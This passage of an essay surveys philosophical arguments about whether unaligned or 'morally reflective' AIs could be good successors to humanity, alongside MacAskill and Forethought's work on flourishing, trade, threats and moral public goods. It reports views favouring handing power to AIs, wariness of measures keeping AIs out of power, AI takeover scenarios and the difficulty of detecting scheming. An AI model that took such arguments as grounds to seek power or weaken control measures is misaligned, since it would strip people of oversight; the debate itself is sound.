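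Even so, Christiano thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his strange example, a civilisation simulates evolution until intelligent beings emerge, tests whether they are kind, and hands them the real world. If every kind civilisation did this instead of risking extinction, they would in effect swap planets. The test would have to check whether the simulated beings would themselves hand over only to kind successors, since otherwise control might pass to anyone a few steps later. The plan would also require simulating a great deal of evolution, which can involve a lot of suffering. Christiano calls it implausible, and it is mainly useful as evidence that unaligned AIs aren't all worthless.

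He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value we would lose by failing to build an aligned one, though he thought more reflection could take that figure down to zero or above 90%. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that low estimates often rest on the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser and on the assumption that AIs will have random or alien preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts. Present systems learn from human writing, which gives this argument some support. A commenter who disagreed with the post admitted that none of his own points made a clear and strong case that unaligned AIs would be less valuable. Others have guessed that an unaligned AI's universe would be worse than an empty one.

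In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice between humans and other minds. They care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors, and give this as a reason to hold off building superintelligence. They expect the machine we would get by rushing to lack feelings, or to have them but not want a universe full of other minds with feelings. Soares tells a story in which such a machine burns the Earth and the worlds of young alien civilisations to put on puppet shows in galaxy after galaxy. The shows are complex, because no two puppets say the same thing, but nobody is there to watch them.

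Respect for different values can therefore be a reason to keep minds with certain values out of power. Yudkowsky and Soares would be happy for a varied civilisation to include a few minds that care nothing for variety, but they wouldn't give such a mind the whole universe. They also don't want to make today's human values permanent, and they think humanity should build superintelligence some day.

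If they are right about the machine, waiting is better on both the human-centred and the impartial outlook. If the AIs would be as good as Sutton seems to hope, going ahead risks less on the impartial outlook. But waiting has some value even while that dispute is unsettled. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the first superintelligence would be a good successor should still want to find out first, provided that waiting makes this possible.

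### Handing over on conditions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Christiano. The blogger thinks humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could become wiser, cleverer and quicker than any human. These AIs should reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their minds. One way to hand over these decisions would be to give digital minds political rights, after which they would gradually outnumber human voters.

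Bentham's Bulldog compares three worlds. In an optimal world, somebody arranges things according to the right values. In a compromise world, an AI acts like a parliament in which each moral theory has as many seats as reflective humans would give it. In an unguided world, people go on roughly as they do now. He guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world. Human control would probably lead to an unguided world, which by these estimates has less than 1% of the value of an optimal one.

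Before any handover, there would have to be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They would also have to be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values for good reasons, and otherwise consistent. They should first do well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. Present models aren't consistent enough, as Bentham's Bulldog says and as the experiments with essays and Reddit posts suggest. Showing that an AI isn't scheming may be harder, because a system seeking power would also run the company well.

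If digital minds can vote, a program that can copy itself a billion times could win any election, so the outcome might depend on who copied themselves fastest. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) mentions that anything distinctively valuable about human values could disappear if digital minds have full voting rights, but also that most future minds could live much worse than they need to if digital minds have too few rights.

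### Can goodness compete?

Handing control to a good AI achieves little if a worse one then outgrows it. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete, and considered a world taken over by pure resource-maximisers, which use whatever they gain to gain more. Nobody left in such a world would spend resources on anything else, though they needn't hate anyone.

Suppose maximisers reinvest everything and grow by 2% a year, while a good civilisation spends a tenth of its surplus on making lives go well and grows by 1.8%. If they start out equal, the maximisers have about seven times as much after 1,000 years. The good civilisation could also reinvest everything until all matter was claimed, and only then start to spend. That works if holding territory takes few resources. If rivals can always attack, it may never be safe to start spending.

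Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their essay for Forethought that patience may give altruists an advantage, because people who care less about the future tend to spend sooner and end up with less. But people with other goals can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come too early for slow savings to matter. They see a separate danger that nobody will choose the future and that something like natural selection will determine it.

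### Why a great future may be a small target

MacAskill divides what could go wrong into failures to survive and failures to flourish. He counts humanity as surviving if it avoids extinction, permanent loss of control and anything else that leaves the future worth roughly nothing. Flourishing, *F*, is how good the future is if humanity survives, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. If *S* is the chance of surviving, making survival certain would add (1 − *S*)*F* to the future's expected value, and making the future as good as possible if we survive would add *S*(1 − *F*).

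MacAskill thinks that *S* is above 80% and *F* below 10%. At those values, certain survival would add 2% of the value of the best possible future, and perfect flourishing would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. He puts the two in the same range of priority rather than treating flourishing as 36 times as urgent, because flourishing may be much harder to influence.

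This calculation sets the value of a future under misaligned AI at about zero, which defenders of AI successors reject. If it were a quarter as good as the human future, a figure loosely based on Christiano's guess, and if every failure to survive led to such a future, making survival certain would add only 1.5%.

The low figure for *F* also needs defending. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and almost entirely free, with no war, a recovered natural world, and hardly any suffering among animals and digital beings. They think even this could be far from the best possible future. If more happy lives make a world better, it may be billions of times too small. Its inhabitants may also have the wrong theory of a good life, and fill distant galaxies with bliss when friendship and knowledge matter too, or with friendship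 and knowledge when only bliss matters. They may have let whoever reached the galaxies first keep them.

The two men treat the value of the future as a product of many such factors, so high scores on some can't make up for a bad score on another. A future that scores 80% on each of ten factors is worth only 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11% of the best. A future that scores 100% on nine of them and 1% on the tenth is worth 1%. A benevolent superintelligence could take good care of everyone and still lose most of the value by being wrong about, say, how many minds to make.

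Serious moral failure is normal by almost any standard. Environmentalists, socialists, religious conservatives and people who want open borders all think the present world falls badly short, for different reasons. At least most of them must be wrong about something important, and whoever controls the future could be too.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define value so that one future is ten times as good as another if a 10% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is as good as getting the other for certain. If the common-sense utopia is worth 10% of the best future, we should hope for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction rather than a guaranteed utopia. That would horrify most people. Moorhouse and MacAskill say their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for such a gamble doesn't mean it would be right to take it on everyone's behalf.

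Someone with easily satisfied values can refuse the gamble because, by those values, the utopia is already nearly as good as a future can be. The two men reply that it is surprisingly hard to state a plausible view on which nearly everything is good enough. That may be true, but many people's horror at the gamble is also evidence about what they value. The idea that a very good future is a small target looks most convincing to people who think that twice as many happy lives are about twice as good.

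### What a minority could buy

It matters less that few possible futures are close to the best if some people are trying to bring one about. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would ever agree on what is best, but they think a minority might work it out and then trade with everyone else to get it. That minority might not need most of the world's wealth, just as a rich enthusiast can collect most of the coins that show Julius Caesar without being anywhere near the richest person in the world, because hardly anyone else wants them as much.

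Suppose that a majority with 98% of all resources runs digital workers who suffer, and doesn't care that they do. Painless workers would use 1% more resources, so switching to them would take about one percentage point of the world's resources. A minority with the other 2% would have almost no power over the workers, but if it cared about them, it could offer the majority 1.5 points to switch, and both sides would be better off.

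People could also divide up space, as in Bostrom's preserve, with the common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and as much happiness as possible everywhere else. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups may also differ in which places they care about, how long they are willing to wait, and which risks they accept, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a galaxy. Superintelligent advisers could find such bargains and make contracts that nobody could break.

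Trade adds less value when both sides have resource-hungry goals and want the same galaxies. They might still find a use that suits both, such as a society of minds that are both blissful and wise. But similar values may not be enough to make this possible. Two groups that worship different gods agree with each other more than either does with an environmentalist, yet they can't share a temple. Even when two sides do find a shared use, each can at most double the value it would have had from its own half of the resources, by getting nearly full value from both halves.

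How much a minority can buy depends on how many others have resource-hungry goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that suitably altruistic people would be ten times as common among people with such goals as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is suitably altruistic, they would make up 1% of that group. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a majority could vote to ban whatever the minority wanted to buy. If only a few people, or one superintelligence, hold all the power, there may be no buyer with the right values.

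The timing of a deal can also matter. People today might give up their claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a comfortable life. But if abundance leaves them with only the wants that take ever more resources to satisfy, they will demand much more in exchange for the same galaxies.

### How threats could undo it

Agents that can trade with each other can also threaten to do things the others hate. Suppose that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he does, she has more to use on things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would have preferred a world without Alice. Altruists are at a disadvantage because they have more to lose and may be unwilling to make threats of their own.

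It might not take many threats to spoil the future. Suppose that a share *t* of all resources goes into carrying them out, the rest produces happiness, and the resulting suffering counts *k* times as much as happiness made with the same resources. The future is then worth

(1 − *t*) − *kt*

which falls to zero when *t* is 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 100, about 1% of resources is enough to cancel everything good. In draft work, MacAskill puts the extra weight on bad things at around 4 to 10. With those figures, it would take between 9% and 20% of resources, and threats on 1% would remove only a few per cent more of the value than the resources they used up.

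Some moral views put a ceiling on how much good a future can contain but none on how much bad. Once a future reaches that ceiling, more happy galaxies can't make up for one full of torment. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a mostly great future is unlikely on such views unless somebody prevents threats. They aren't sure that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable, or that everyone would agree to it, and they say they haven't looked into the subject deeply. Few people have written about threats in public, partly because describing them could make them more common.

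### When a joint pledge pays

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of bargain that works even among people whose goals can always use more resources. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it, such as an end to factory farming. Each of them may want it too little to pay for it alone.

Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. They can each fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everybody values a little. To each person, a galaxy of their own simulations is worth 1, and a galaxy of happy civilisations is worth 0.001, whoever owns it. Someone acting alone would give up 1 to gain 0.001, so they keep their galaxy for their simulations. But if everyone pledges their galaxy to happy civilisations, each person gives up 1 and gets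 a million happy galaxies, which are worth 1,000 to them.

In general, let N be the number of people and *w* the weight each of them gives to the shared good. Alone, a person gains *w* for each unit they give up, so they give nothing if *w* is below 1. If everyone gives a unit, each person gains N*w*. The pledge is therefore worth making for everyone when

N × *w* > 1

This changes the result for the machine with a hungry goal, which valued others a millionth as much as that goal. One such machine would still give nothing away. But if more than a million of them controlled the galaxies, had different private goals and cared about the same weak minds, each would do better if they all pledged everything to those minds. Machines with *w* at zero would gain nothing from the pledge.

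The same condition makes the number of people who hold power important. Forethought gives an example with ten billion people and $100 trillion, in which everyone values their private projects five billion times as much as the shared good. N × *w* is then 2, and if people can coordinate, about $99 trillion goes to the shared good and the rest to basic needs. If they can't, or if one person owns everything, the shared good gets nothing. With four billion people, N × *w* would be only 0.8 and nobody would want the pledge.

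Keeping people to the pledge is difficult. In the example with a million galaxies, someone who keeps their galaxy while everyone else gives gets 999.999 from the others and 1 from their own, or 1,000.999 in all. That is more than the 1,000 they would get by giving too, so everyone is tempted to cheat. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove the temptation, but if each person were independently 99.9999% likely to sign, all million would do so only about 37% of the time. If the contract needed only 90% of them to sign, each person could hope to be among the 10% who don't give.

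Advanced technology could make this worse. Someone who expected a contract might alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that the organisers would have no reason to ask them to contribute. If everyone did that, there would be no contract. Forethought therefore prefers governments that tax people and spend the money on what they vote for. Among superintelligences, that would require an authority strong enough to tax them, and whoever controlled it would be very powerful.

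Evidential cooperation avoids some of this, because even a lone ruler would have partners elsewhere, and if the ruler cheats, that is evidence that those partners are cheating too. But this depends on the ruler's choices being correlated with theirs, which DiGiovanni doubts.

Pledges can also fund the wrong things. If a nationalist values the good of the nation 100 times as much as a good that everyone shares, a pledge with a billion fellow citizens to fund the national good is worth ten times as much to them as a pledge with ten billion people worldwide to fund the shared one. Humans might jointly fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers, or happy minds like their own when other kinds could be happier. A group with shared values is also easier to threaten, because one threat frightens all of them.

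Some people wouldn't respond to the pledge at all. Many donors today seem to give a fixed share of their income, however much good a dollar does. If people still behave like that when they own galaxies, they won't give any more even if their giving achieves a thousand times as much.

### What each view recommends now

Someone with a human-centred outlook should work mainly on preventing a takeover and on making sure that an AI that took over would spare people. Someone focused on suffering would work more on preventing threats and finding ways to run tool minds that can't suffer. They would care less about whether the galaxies end up full or empty.

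Sutton's view suggests we needn't resist being replaced. Faggella's implies that we should first work out what makes a successor worthy. Christiano would try to build an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably good, because an aligned AI leaves people free to decide later. He treats good successors as a backup plan, and in 2018 he guessed that which AIs would be good successors was the most important question in moral philosophy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to train AIs to have good character and an interest in moral argument, and is wary of measures that keep AIs out of power for now, because these might keep them out permanently.

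MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future looks like and shouldn't commit to any particular picture. He would aim for a state he calls "viatopia", in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make the big decisions after careful thought. His measures include preventing autocracy, making rules for space, giving AIs some rights and marking early agreements as temporary. Forethought adds that power should be widely spread but governments should still be able to collect taxes.

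In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill use arithmetic to argue against treating the belief that great futures are rare as a reason to seize power and impose one's own values. If nobody else would ever come to share their values, someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by one part in a million. If many others would come to share them, the same person could do as much good by raising humanity's chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand, which seems easier.

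Yudkowsky and Soares recommend stopping work on superintelligence for the foreseeable future. By Ord's estimate, waiting a century would shrink what we could ever reach by about one fifty-millionth. On the impartial outlook, the wait would be worthwhile if it improved the expected value of the future by more than that fraction. On the human-centred outlook, the choice is harder because most people now alive would die during that century, including some whom a benevolent superintelligence might have saved.
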